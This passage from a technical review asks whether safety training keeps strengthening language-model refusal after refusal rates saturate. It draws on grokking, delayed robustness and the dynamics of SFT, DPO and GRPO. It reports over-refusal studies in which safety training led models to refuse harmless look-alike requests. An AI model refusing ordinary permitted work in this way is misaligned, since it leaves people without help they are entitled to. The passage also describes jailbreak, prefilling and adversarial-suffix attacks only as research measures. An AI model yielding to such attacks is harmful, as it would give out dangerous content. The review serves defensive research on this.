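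Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay instead to the size of the weights. Training loss can be low across a wide range of weight sizes, while test loss is low only in a narrower range. A network that starts with weights above the narrower range can fit its training data long before the weights shrink into that range. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

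The training data also limit how widely the model can apply the general rule. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Progress Measures* that test accuracy could level off below 100% when too many of the unseen problems were far from any training example. They also found that grokking faded as they added layers to the transformer, so it may not occur in language models with dozens of layers.

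Varied training data may remove the delay. In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) added random noise to the inputs during training, and their networks generalised sooner. A network trained with noise treated $a+b$ and $b+a$ alike as soon as it had fitted the training data, whereas one trained normally did not do so until it grokked the whole task. Tan and Huang suggest that grokking is uncommon in normal practice because developers often train on altered copies of their data. Safety datasets that contain many rewordings and jailbreaks of the same request might have a similar effect.

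### Delayed robustness

Before grokking, the arithmetic networks failed on nearly all new problems, whereas safety-trained models at the refusal ceiling already refuse almost every new, ordinary harmful prompt. A late change in refusal would therefore have to show up on harder inputs, such as jailbreaks. This makes delayed robustness a closer parallel, in which a model becomes resistant to adversarial inputs long after its ordinary test accuracy has levelled off.

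Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) found this in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* by attacking networks throughout ordinary training. After each update, they altered test images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the network's loss while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The networks never trained on the altered images.

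An 18-layer network learning to classify CIFAR-10 photographs began to resist the attack after about 10,000 steps, and by step 200,000 it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary ones. A much smaller network learning from 1,000 handwritten digits began to resist at about the same step, after about 2,000 passes through them. Humayun and colleagues saw the same pattern in several other image classifiers and in a small GPT-style model that predicted the next character of Shakespeare. They attacked the GPT-style model by altering the vectors that represent the text inside the network, whereas someone attacking a chat model can usually change only the text.

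Their explanation concerns the shape of the function a network computes. Each standard neuron switches on or off at a border in the space of possible inputs, and the network is linear between borders. "Local complexity" is the number of these borders near a given input. If there are many, a small change to the input can move it into a region where the network behaves quite differently.

In these experiments, local complexity near the data usually fell at first, rose while the network fitted its training set, and then fell again. During the second fall, the borders moved away from the data and gathered near the boundary between classes, leaving each image in a larger region where the network's behaviour was simpler. This movement always began before robustness improved. Humayun and colleagues do not know why the movement happens so late.

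Most of these networks had no weight decay, so delayed robustness doesn't depend on the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues described. Robustness appeared sooner with more data and larger networks, and later with randomly labelled data. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over a batch of examples, prevented or greatly delayed it.

The networks may be less robust than they appeared when attacked with PGD. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and in a very confident network that gradient can be too small to compute accurately. The attack then fails even if other altered images would fool the network. Growing margins could cause this failure without any reorganisation.

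Humayun and colleagues mention a possible link to neural collapse, another change that occurs late in training, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. After a classifier reaches zero training error, its final-layer representations of examples in the same class become nearly identical, while the centres of the classes spread out evenly. If refusal behaved this way, harmful training prompts would have nearly identical representations in the last layer, clearly separate from those of harmless prompts. But a disguised harmful request could still be grouped with the harmless ones.

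### Massive activations

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, later proposed a cause of delayed robustness and tested the effect with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that is harder to defeat by accident than PGD alone. They again found that robustness improved as the borders moved away from the data, in image classifiers and in a small language model. This partly answers the doubt about vanishing gradients.

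Fahradyan and colleagues propose that the cause is massive activations, a handful of values inside a network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. For a layer that receives the representation $x$, the distance from $x$ to the border of a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ is $|w^\top x + b|/\|w\|$. A single huge entry in $x$ tends to increase this distance for many neurons at once, so a small change to the input is less likely to cross a border. They proved this for a simplified network without attention or normalisation layers.

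They then set the four or six largest activations to zero in three trained models. The table shows accuracy and the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack.

| Model | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, largest set to zero | Unchanged under attack, intact | Unchanged under attack, largest set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer | 71.9% | 59.4% | 39.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-style model, Shakespeare | 63.5% | 26.0% | 59.4% | 2.0% |
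| Pythia 160M | 41.2% | 21.1% | 6.6% | 1.0% |

Setting the same number of random activations to zero made little difference. The large activations matter, but removing them also damaged ordinary accuracy, so the test does not isolate their effect on robustness.

Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers saved checkpoints throughout pretraining. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version, massive activations grew, local complexity fell and robustness to altered token vectors rose at about the same time. But these changes came relatively early in training, soon after accuracy levelled off. Fahradyan and colleagues suspect that they came earlier because Pythia's dataset is much larger, as more data had made robustness appear sooner in the earlier experiments.

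This result comes from training models to predict the next token in ordinary text, and it complicates the case for a late change in refusal. Safety training starts from a pretrained model that has probably already reorganised in this way, and it might not do so again during relatively short fine-tuning. However, language models can learn some rules late. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which language models learned the hierarchical structure of sentences only after extensive training.

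### Reinforcement learning on one example

The closest case in a modern language model comes from mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. At each step the model produced 1,024 answers, and GRPO reinforced the correct ones. Accuracy on the problem approached 100% before step 100, but the average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. In a separate run on a geometry problem, training accuracy also levelled off before step 100, and the average test score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

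Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalisation. It continued even after the model had badly overfitted. Late in training, the model's reasoning about the sail problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

The effect did not appear when they trained on a set of 1,209 problems, but that run was not a real test of it because training accuracy had not levelled off after 2,000 steps. Test scores had stopped improving significantly after about step 1,000. It remains unknown what happens after accuracy on a larger training set reaches its ceiling. This matters for refusal because developers train on many harmful prompts rather than one.

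GRPO should have nothing left to reinforce when every answer in a group is correct, because every score equals the group's average. Wang and colleagues attribute the continued learning to an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards varied output. The bonus kept the model exploring, so it still made occasional mistakes. At 99.5% accuracy, about five of the 1,024 answers at each step would be wrong. A rare mistake has a strong effect because, in a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer gets a weight of about −2.65 and each correct one about +0.38.

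Their other experiments support this explanation. Without the entropy bonus, the model improved little after about step 150. Adding the bonus raised the average score by 2.3 points, and making the sampling more random added another 0.8. They suggest that the solved problem may act as a check on exploration, because training penalises any new way of reasoning that gets the known answer wrong.

This is probably not grokking in the sense of Nanda and colleagues. Training with only the GRPO term that reinforces better answers raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 36.0% to 71.8%, or to 71.4% with weight decay. A large part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the required format, since rewarding the format alone brought the score to 65.0%. But the format can't account for all of the later improvement. The model already used it in about 97% of its answers by step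 60, and its score still rose from 69.8% to 74.0% by step 1,860.

A similar process could strengthen refusal on new prompts, provided the model still complied occasionally during training. With 1,024 answers per step, a model that refuses with probability 0.995 would comply about five times per step, while one that refuses with probability 0.99999 would comply about once every 100 steps. An entropy bonus large enough to keep producing these failures would therefore also keep the refusal margin on the training prompts from growing very large. Refusal might strengthen on new prompts while the margin on the training prompts barely moved, which is nearly the opposite of what max-margin bias predicts.

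### Whether safety training meets the conditions

If refusal groks, attack success rates should stay high for a long time after the refusal rate reaches its ceiling and then fall fairly sharply. Judging by the small experiments, safety fine-tuning seldom lasts long enough for this. Power and colleagues had to train about 1,000 times as long as it took to fit the data, and the digit classifier needed thousands of passes, whereas fine-tuning usually involves only a few. Developers could train for longer, but they would also have to keep reusing a fairly small dataset, since larger ones tend to shorten or remove the delay.

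Weight decay during fine-tuning is also probably too weak for a comparable cleanup. With the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, each step removed 0.1% of every weight, so a weight that no longer helped reduce the loss would shrink about 22,000-fold over 10,000 steps. If a developer fine-tuned a large model for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the same weight would shrink by only about 0.1%. Many fine-tuning methods, such as direct preference optimisation, also keep the model close to a reference copy. Power and colleagues found that pulling the weights back towards their starting values helped generalisation too, though less than pulling them towards zero. However, a reference copy constrains the model's outputs rather than its weights, so it might not remove a shortcut that gives the right outputs.

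Delayed robustness can appear without weight decay and comes sooner in larger networks, so its conditions are easier to meet. But in the image experiments it still took many passes through the data, and it was robustness to tiny numerical changes, whereas a jailbreak may involve rewriting the whole request.

It is also unclear whether the general rule for refusal needs smaller weights than the alternatives. In modular addition, one short calculation replaces thousands of memorised answers. Deciding whether a request would help someone do harm takes judgement about intent and knowledge of many subjects, including chemistry, computer security and medicine. A pretrained model may already have much of that knowledge. Safety training would then only have to connect it to refusal, and the model could learn the general rule early, without a plateau first. If the model instead finds a few words or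 phrasings that identify nearly all the harmful prompts in its training set, that shortcut may need smaller weights than the general rule. Weight decay would then favour the shortcut, and longer training could entrench it.

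## The view that learning stops once refusals are consistent

Training changes a model in response to errors, and a model that already refuses every harmful prompt makes hardly any on those prompts. It may therefore learn almost nothing more about refusal, however long training continues, whereas a growing margin and a late reorganisation both require training to keep changing the model. How nearly learning stops depends on the method, because supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and group-based reinforcement learning each respond to a different kind of error.

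### What supervised fine-tuning still corrects

In SFT, the push on each token of a written refusal is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 50 times smaller when $p$ is 0.99 than when it is 0.5, and 5,000 times smaller when $p$ is 0.9999. It never reaches zero, and the small push that remains produces the logarithmic growth in the max-margin theorem. Both sides can therefore accept that the margin keeps rising under SFT, but they disagree about whether it rises enough to matter.

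Much of the remaining push may concern wording. Suppose a model opens its answers to a harmful prompt with "I can't" 60% of the time, "I'm sorry" 39.9% and "Sure" 0.1%. A training refusal that begins "I can't" pushes that opening up by 0.4, "I'm sorry" down by 0.399 and "Sure" down by only 0.001. If the training data use the two refusing openings in about the same proportions as the model, the pushes between them cancel on average, leaving only the 0.001 push against "Sure". The loss on this token stays near 0.67 nats throughout, so a developer who looked only at the loss might think the model still had a lot to learn about refusing.

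The strength of the training signal also varies with position in the answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the weakness of many safety-trained models to gradients that concentrate on the first few tokens and leave later positions undertrained. Attackers exploit this by getting the model to begin its answer with harmful text. A model could therefore have almost nothing left to learn about starting a refusal and still be poor at stopping a harmful answer partway through.

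If a run contained only refusals at the ceiling, Adam would largely compensate for their tiny gradients. But developers usually mix in ordinary requests, and the model assigns much lower probability to those answers. Their gradients keep Adam's divisor large for every weight that both kinds of example use, so the refusals' share of each step shrinks with $1-p$.

### When direct preference optimisation saturates

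DPO weights the gradient from each pair of answers by $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the increase, in nats, in the refusal's log-probability relative to the harmful answer's since the start of the run. The weight starts at 0.5, when $\Delta$ is zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to about 0.007 once $\Delta$ reaches 50 nats. Because $\Delta$ adds up over whole answers, this takes a gain of only half a nat per token over 100 tokens. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weight falls to the same level at 10 nats.

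Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that learning can stop too early under DPO. DPO compares two answers, so its updates can shrink because the harmful answer has become rare, even if the refusal has not become likely. Suppose training lowers the harmful answer's log-probability by 20 nats and leaves the refusal at 10%, while other answers take up the difference. With $\beta = 0.5$, the DPO weight is then about 0.00005, whereas SFT would still push the refusal up with a strength of 0.9. When Zhao and colleagues trained two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with DPO, refusal tokens became less probable after a harmful opening than in the original models.

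That problem arises before a model refuses reliably. At the ceiling, DPO can push harder towards refusal than SFT does. In a choice between two single tokens, DPO raises the refusal's logit by $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which doesn't depend on $p$. If a model already refuses with probability 0.999 when DPO begins, the first push is 0.05 for $\beta = 0.1$, against 0.001 for SFT. Starting another round with the current model as the reference resets $\Delta$ to zero and restores the full weight. Repeated rounds of DPO could therefore keep widening the refusal margin on prompts the model never fails, so the claim that learning stops is weakest for this method.

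### Whether a different loss avoids saturation

Zhao and colleagues propose a loss called DOOR, which combines SFT on refusals with a penalty that makes harmful answers less likely. They state that the loss's push on the refusal's logit is always 1, which "allows for a constant and sustained increase" in the refusal's probability. If that were true, it would be a counterexample to the idea that learning stops.

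But their formula has another term, an average over all the answers that the model might give, and near the ceiling this term cancels the constant push. Write $s_y$ for the logit of answer $y$. Once the harmful answer has become rare compared with the reference, what remains of the gradient is

$$\nabla s_{\text{refusal}} - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla s_y] = (1-p)\,\nabla s_{\text{refusal}} - \sum_{y \ne \text{refusal}} \pi(y)\,\nabla s_y.$$

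When the model nearly always refuses, the average consists almost entirely of the refusal's own gradient. At $p = 0.999$, the averaging term reduces the push from 1 to 0.001, exactly as in SFT. Zhao and colleagues describe this term as mild regularisation that lowers every logit a little, which is fair only while no single answer dominates.

Their results also suggest that the method's success does not come from the constant push. They tested prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. On Llama-3-8B, these attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time against the original model and 21.0% after DPO. DOOR reduced the rate to 5.5%, but SFT alone reached 7.1% when its data included refusals that follow a harmful opening. Ordinary SFT with these examples therefore provides most of DOOR's advantage over DPO.

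### Unanimous groups in reinforcement learning

Learning can stop completely in group-based reinforcement learning. With a pass/fail reward, every answer in a group of refusals gets a weight of zero, so the model learns from a prompt only if at least one of its sampled answers complies. If the model refuses with probability $p$ and training samples eight answers, a group contains both kinds of answer with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$, which is approximately $1 - p^8$ when $p$ is close to 1.

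| Probability of refusing | Mixed groups | Prompts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 0.9999 | 0.08% | 1,250 |

A run that went once through 5,000 harmful prompts at a refusal probability of 0.9999 would contain about four informative groups.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) treats the learning signal on problems with pass/fail rewards as proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.032 at $p = 0.999$. This overestimates the signal at the ceiling, because it assumes groups large enough to contain failures regularly. With eight answers per group, the average push on the log-odds of refusing is about $2.65(1-p)$, or 0.0026. That is still more than the 0.001 from SFT, if each answer counts as a single choice between refusing and complying. Over a very long run, GRPO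 would therefore strengthen refusal at least as much as SFT. But nearly all of the strengthening would come from rare, strong updates, and a short run might contain none.

In practice, most of those updates would come from the few prompts that the model refuses least reliably. Suppose the model refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful prompts with probability 0.9999 and the other ten with probability 0.9. One pass would produce about 0.8 mixed groups from the 990 prompts and 5.7 from the ten. Training would mostly strengthen refusal on the ten, and any strengthening on the rest would have to come from generalisation. Some versions of GRPO, such as DAPO, filter out prompts on which the model almost always succeeds, so they may remove the 990 from training.

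*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) reports this failure in safety training. As a model's behaviour becomes more consistent, the answers within a group differ less in safety and the training signal gradually vanishes, even though unsafe behaviour persists. A model that consistently refuses the training prompts may still comply with other harmful prompts, and a group in which all eight answers comply also gives no signal.

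The usual training charts may not show the problem. In the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends recording the share of groups in which every answer gets the same score, and counting all-right and all-wrong groups separately. In safety training, these would be groups in which every answer is a refusal and groups in which every answer complies. The loss is a poor guide because its other terms can keep changing while the reward has no effect.

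### What a graded reward changes

A group of eight refusals can still produce an update if the grader gives them different scores. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so even tiny differences produce a full-sized update. If seven refusals score 0.90 and one scores 0.92, the best one gets a weight of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. A pass/fail reward would give the same weights to a group of one refusal and seven harmful answers.

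The update then reinforces whatever makes some refusals score higher than others. If the grader gives higher scores to refusals with a short explanation or an offer of safe help, the model learns to refuse in that style, which need not change its log-odds of refusing over complying. Verma also warns that a graded reward creates more ways to raise the score without doing the task better. Scoring how much usable harmful detail each answer contains could avoid part of this problem, but eight refusals with no such detail would again get the same score.

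Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained Qwen3 models of two sizes on mathematics problems that the models had solved in all eight attempts. They added several kinds of graded score to the pass/fail reward and compared average results on eight tests of reasoning and instruction-following. Scores from a reward model raised the average at both sizes, from 38.7 with standard GRPO to 40.2 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Rewarding varied reasoning lowered that model's average to 35.1.

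### Other limits on late learning

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose refusing earns 1, complying earns 0 and the penalty has weight $\kappa$. The best trade-off is then a refusal margin $1/\kappa$ above the reference model's, or 10 nats for $\kappa = 0.1$. GRPO's rescaling changes the exact figure. When all the answers in a group refuse, the reward has no effect and only the penalty still acts. If the reference model refuses less reliably, the penalty may weaken refusal slightly until a failure appears and the reward strengthens it again.

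Weight decay also limits the margin's growth, though with AdamW the limit may be very high. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) showed that the margin settles near $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the tiny constant in Adam's divisor. At the usual $10^{-8}$ this is 18.4 nats, or about one failure in 100 million. Small transformers that learned modular addition stopped at 17.9 with weight decay, but their margins kept rising without it. Most fine-tuning runs probably end long before the margin gets that high.

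The model may be learning nothing useful even while the margin grows. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on arithmetic and tracked the direction of each update. After training accuracy reached 100%, the updates lined up closely with the direction that multiplies all the logits by a constant. For the output layer, the cosine similarity reached 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. If late safety training works like this, the raw refusal margin will rise but the model will refuse the same requests as before.

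Scaling can also stop learning through rounding. To turn logits into probabilities, a computer subtracts the largest logit from each one and adds up the exponentials of the results. The leading answer contributes 1 to this sum, and the others contribute tiny amounts. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about $10^{-7}$ to 1 leaves it unchanged, so when the other contributions total less than that, the leading answer's computed probability is exactly 1. The loss and the gradient on that answer's logit then become exactly zero. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, networks stopped improving on new problems when this rounding began, and 64-bit arithmetic delayed it.

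They also prevented it in two ways. One was to replace the softmax, the function that converts logits into probabilities, which let networks learn the general rule without weight decay. The other was to use an optimiser that removed the part of each update pointing along the existing weights, which led to quick generalisation with no long plateau. These results help explain why Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay but Nanda and colleagues did not. With enough data, a network can generalise before rounding stops it, but with less data, rounding may stop it first unless weight decay restrains the logits.

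Barron and colleagues calculated that the cutoff falls at a margin of about 16.6 nats in 32-bit arithmetic but only 5.5 nats in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. A margin of 5.5 nats corresponds to a probability of 99.6%, so if a developer computed the loss in bfloat16, the push on a refusal token would disappear at roughly the point where a test starts to show a perfect score. Some learning would continue, because the competing tokens still receive small downward pushes. The Adam optimizer can magnify this imbalance into sudden jumps. On one arithmetic task, such a jump cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, whereas a corrected formula let it rise to 85%. Barron and colleagues consider margins this extreme uncommon in standard large-scale training, and neither they nor Prieto and colleagues studied refusal.

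### Building failures into saturated prompts

If learning stops because failures are rare, developers can try to supply more failures. Several papers from 2026 do this for mathematics. Kim and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of 7,500 problems 128 times. They selected the 2,147 problems that it got wrong between one and seven times, took one wrong answer to each, and cut that answer off at a point from which the model still reached the right answer about half the time. In training, the model continued from the problem and this partial wrong answer, so most groups of sampled answers contained both right and wrong ones.

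The model's average on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same 2,147 problems brought it to only 40.7%, while training on the same number of new problems of medium difficulty brought it to 44.0%. So the model could still learn about as much from the saturated problems as from new ones, but ordinary sampling rarely reached the states it could learn from. Progress later levelled off, and training on a new set of faulty beginnings from the improved model added another half a point.

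The model also became better at recovering from mistakes. When Kim and colleagues gave it the first 30% of a wrong solution, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. But the first 30% of a correct solution raised its accuracy by only 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original. Practice at abandoning bad reasoning apparently also made the model somewhat more likely to abandon good reasoning.

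The failures must be realistic. Yang and colleagues had the model write deliberately wrong solutions and put two into each group of eight. This raised the average from 38.7 to 41.2 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 28.9 to 31.5 for a smaller one. Taking correct solutions and changing only their final answers lowered the averages to 33.4 and 27.7, even though the groups were just as mixed. Adding imaginary zero scores to each group also hurt the larger model's performance. Those scores gave every correct answer a positive weight but gave no information about how a wrong answer differs from a right one.

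Yang and colleagues' baseline suggests that a measured ceiling may not be a real one. Ordinary GRPO training on these supposedly saturated problems still raised the larger model's average by 3.0 points. One likely reason is that eight correct answers in a row don't prove saturation. A problem the model solves only 90% of the time has a 43% chance of passing that filter.

More varied sampling is another way to find failures. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated half of each group normally and the other half by choosing evenly among the model's more probable next tokens. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.7% on a hard mathematics competition, against 26.6% with GRPO. On Yang and colleagues' saturated problems, however, the same method did worse than GRPO with a model of that size. It also seems poorly suited to refusal. It excludes tokens below a probability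 threshold, which would rule out a very unlikely "Sure", and it samples the first tokens normally, although they often determine whether the model refuses.

In safety training, the equivalent of a faulty beginning is the start of a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues add a randomly chosen number of a harmful answer's first few tokens to the prompt and train the model to refuse from there. A model that almost always refuses the plain prompt may be quite unlikely to refuse after such an opening, so $1-p$ is large again. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a version for group-based reinforcement learning. This version inserts unsafe reasoning from a less safe model and trains the model being trained to recover, calculating the weights only for tokens after the inserted text. Using another model's failures also avoids having to search for rare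 natural ones.

This approach changes the training examples, so it largely presupposes that ordinary training runs out of signal. How well its effects generalise to other attacks has to be tested separately. On Llama-3-8B, Zhao and colleagues' DOOR also reduced the success rate of an attack that appends an optimised string of text, from 30.7% to 9.3%. It reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks, which the training data did not include, only from 52.1% to 48.9%.

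Training a model to break off harmful answers can also teach it to break off harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this happened with a variant of DOOR that gives extra weight to key refusal words, because some of their randomly truncated answers contained nothing harmful yet. To counter this, the reinforcement learning version inserts reasoning from an overcautious model that is heading towards refusing a harmless prompt, and trains the model to recover by helping.

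## The view that more training makes refusal broader, not stronger

Once a model refuses every harmful test prompt, further training may mostly change how it treats harmless ones. Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse, and if little in the data counteracts this, the model can start to refuse requests that merely look dangerous. Attack success rates might also fall, because a model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer. A lower attack success rate is therefore not enough to show that refusal has become stronger.

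Researchers have studied over-refusal directly in safety-trained language models, so this view rests less on analogy than the max-margin and grokking arguments do. But nearly all the refusal experiments below vary the training data or method rather than how long training continues past the ceiling.

### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Suppose a training set pairs 10,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 10,000 ordinary requests, for recipes or essays, with helpful answers. A model could fit these data equally well by judging harm or by the shortcut of refusing anything that mentions weapons, drugs or breaking in. The two rules differ only on harmless prompts that mention these topics, such as a question about getting into one's own locked car. The training set has no such prompts, so judging harm doesn't lower the loss any more than the shortcut does.

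Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested how far refusal spreads beyond harmful prompts. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harmful intent and keep everything else. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which rarely refuses anything, refused 3.6% of these rewrites before fine-tuning and all of them after fine-tuning on the harmful prompts and refusals alone. It then also refused 96% of much looser rewrites, which kept little more than the general topic. When the training included harmless prompts and gave them 80% of the weight, the model still refused 71% of the close rewrites.

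Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, describe the same effect in terms of gradients. Let $m$ be the log-odds of refusing over answering a harmless look-alike. A small step of gradient descent on harmful examples, with learning rate $\eta$, changes it by about

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\ \bar{g}_{\text{harmful}}\rangle.$$

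Here $\bar{g}_{\text{harmful}}$ is the average gradient from the harmful examples. The other two gradients would come from training the model to refuse the look-alike or to answer it. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from different harmful examples were similar, so their effects add up. They were also more similar to the gradients for refusing the look-alikes than to those for answering them, which tends to make $\Delta m$ positive.

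Refusal could keep getting broader past the ceiling. Suppose a model refuses a look-alike 12% of the time, a margin of −2 nats, and every nat added to the margin on harmful prompts adds half a nat to the margin on the look-alike. When the margin on harmful prompts has risen from 6.9 to 10.9 nats, the model refuses the look-alike half the time. A test of 300 harmful prompts would probably show 100% refusal both before and after. The margin on harmful prompts has also grown in this example, so the mechanism supports the claim that refusal gets broader but not the claim that it doesn't get stronger. Under supervised fine-tuning, both changes slow down as the harmful examples' gradients shrink.

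### Training on jailbreaks that sometimes work

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, produced severe over-refusal while trying to make models resist jailbreaks. They sampled 64 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and kept the 2,388 prompts that drew both harmful and safe answers. They trained the model for one pass on half of these prompts, each paired with one of the model's own safe answers. One run used the half with the highest failure rates, and another used a random half. Two more runs alternated the same jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical framings. A control run used only ordinary harmless prompts.

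| Training data | Attack success | Refusal of harmless, jailbreak-shaped prompts | Refusal of ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts (control) | 12.8% | 28–32% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 74–79% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, plus harmless | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% |
| Random half, plus harmless | 7.9% | 30–40% | 16.7% |

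A smaller model (3 billion parameters) changed even more. Attack success fell from 20.1% to about 1%, and refusal of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 90–94% across two test sets. The control run had a much smaller effect in both models, so the jailbreak data caused most of the over-refusal.

Some of the apparent robustness was probably also over-refusal. With the random half, adding harmless prompts removed most of the extra refusals, but it also cut the improvement in attack success from 8.4 points to 3.6. The model had apparently learned, in part, to refuse any prompt that resembled a jailbreak, whether or not it was harmful.

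The study provides little direct evidence about training past the ceiling, because Gupta and colleagues left out the 2,607 prompts that never drew a harmful answer in 64 attempts. About half of the prompts they kept drew harmful answers in fewer than 10% of attempts. The random half included many of these, and training on it increased over-refusal nearly as much as training on the hardest half did. Apparently, a prompt doesn't have to draw harmful answers often for training on it to make refusal broader. It is unknown whether prompts that almost never draw harmful answers would have the same effect.

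### The share and variety of refusals in the data

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on training mixes with different proportions of safety examples. They tested it on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to "smash" an exam. The false refusal rate rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when safety data made up 40% of the mix. It dipped from 86% to 81% as the share went from 50% to 70%, then reached 97% when the mix was all safety data.

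The levels of false refusal are hard to interpret. A rate of 63% is surprisingly high for a model fine-tuned without safety data, and the study confusingly labels it the "precision" of rejecting harmless prompts. Increasing the share of safety data also reduced the share of other data, so the model may have performed worse because it had fewer helpful answers to learn from. The study doesn't vary training time.

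Liu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to repetitive wording in the refusals used for training. In one widely used safety dataset, only 4.8% of the two-word sequences in the answers were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. They argue that a model quickly memorises these stock phrases and then produces them too readily. If so, more passes over the same refusals might increase over-refusal, though they didn't test this.

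They also traced the problem to the model's internal activity and added a term to the loss to correct it. False refusals on XSTest fell by 35 percentage points, while scores on the safety benchmarks rose. Their explanation is less reliable than this result, because they say the term penalises activity concentrated in a few directions, but the formula they give rewards it.

### Margins that grow without knowledge

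Longer training may also make a language model more confident in its mistakes, as it did with Soudry and colleagues' image classifier. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that DPO does this with facts the model hasn't learned. They consider two answers about an unfamiliar person or place that are about equally unlikely under the reference model. DPO's gradient on such a pair never quite reaches zero, so training keeps raising the margin between the answers. Since the model has learned nothing that favours either answer, they argue, training lowers the loss by scaling up the model's final logits.

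The same is true of facts the model does know. Because the push keeps shrinking, Huang and colleagues' proof doesn't show how large the margins become in a real run. To measure that, they trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten epochs and tested it on 22,267 factual questions. Between the first epoch and the tenth, the average gap between the model's two highest logits rose from 3.61 to 4.51, while its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose from 1,630 to 2,409 by epoch 8, then fell to 2,137.

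This experiment varies training time, but it measures factual answers rather than refusals. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth, so the effect isn't universal. When Huang and colleagues capped the DPO margin, Mistral-7B's accuracy stayed at 47.6% and it made 1,480 confident errors after ten epochs.

A refusal margin could mislead in a similar way. A model that doesn't recognise a chemical's name may be unable to tell whether a question about that chemical is dangerous. Training could still produce a refusal margin of 10 nats on the question, but the margin would reflect training pressure more than any judgement of harm.

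### When the preferred refusal becomes less likely

With DPO, refusal can even weaken while the loss's margin between preferred and rejected answers grows, because both answers can lose probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may mean much the same as the preferred one or the opposite.

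They showed this by training small models to prefer "No" to "Never", which often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". This can happen because a model computes a word's logit by multiplying the word's vector by a vector that represents the context. Suppose, for simplicity, that these vectors are single numbers, with "Yes" at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context in the direction of their difference, $2-3=-1$. If it moves by exactly that amount, the logit of "Never" falls by 3 and that of "No" by 2, while that of "Yes" rises by 2. This raises "No" by one nat relative to "Never", as intended, but also raises "Yes" by four nats relative to "No".

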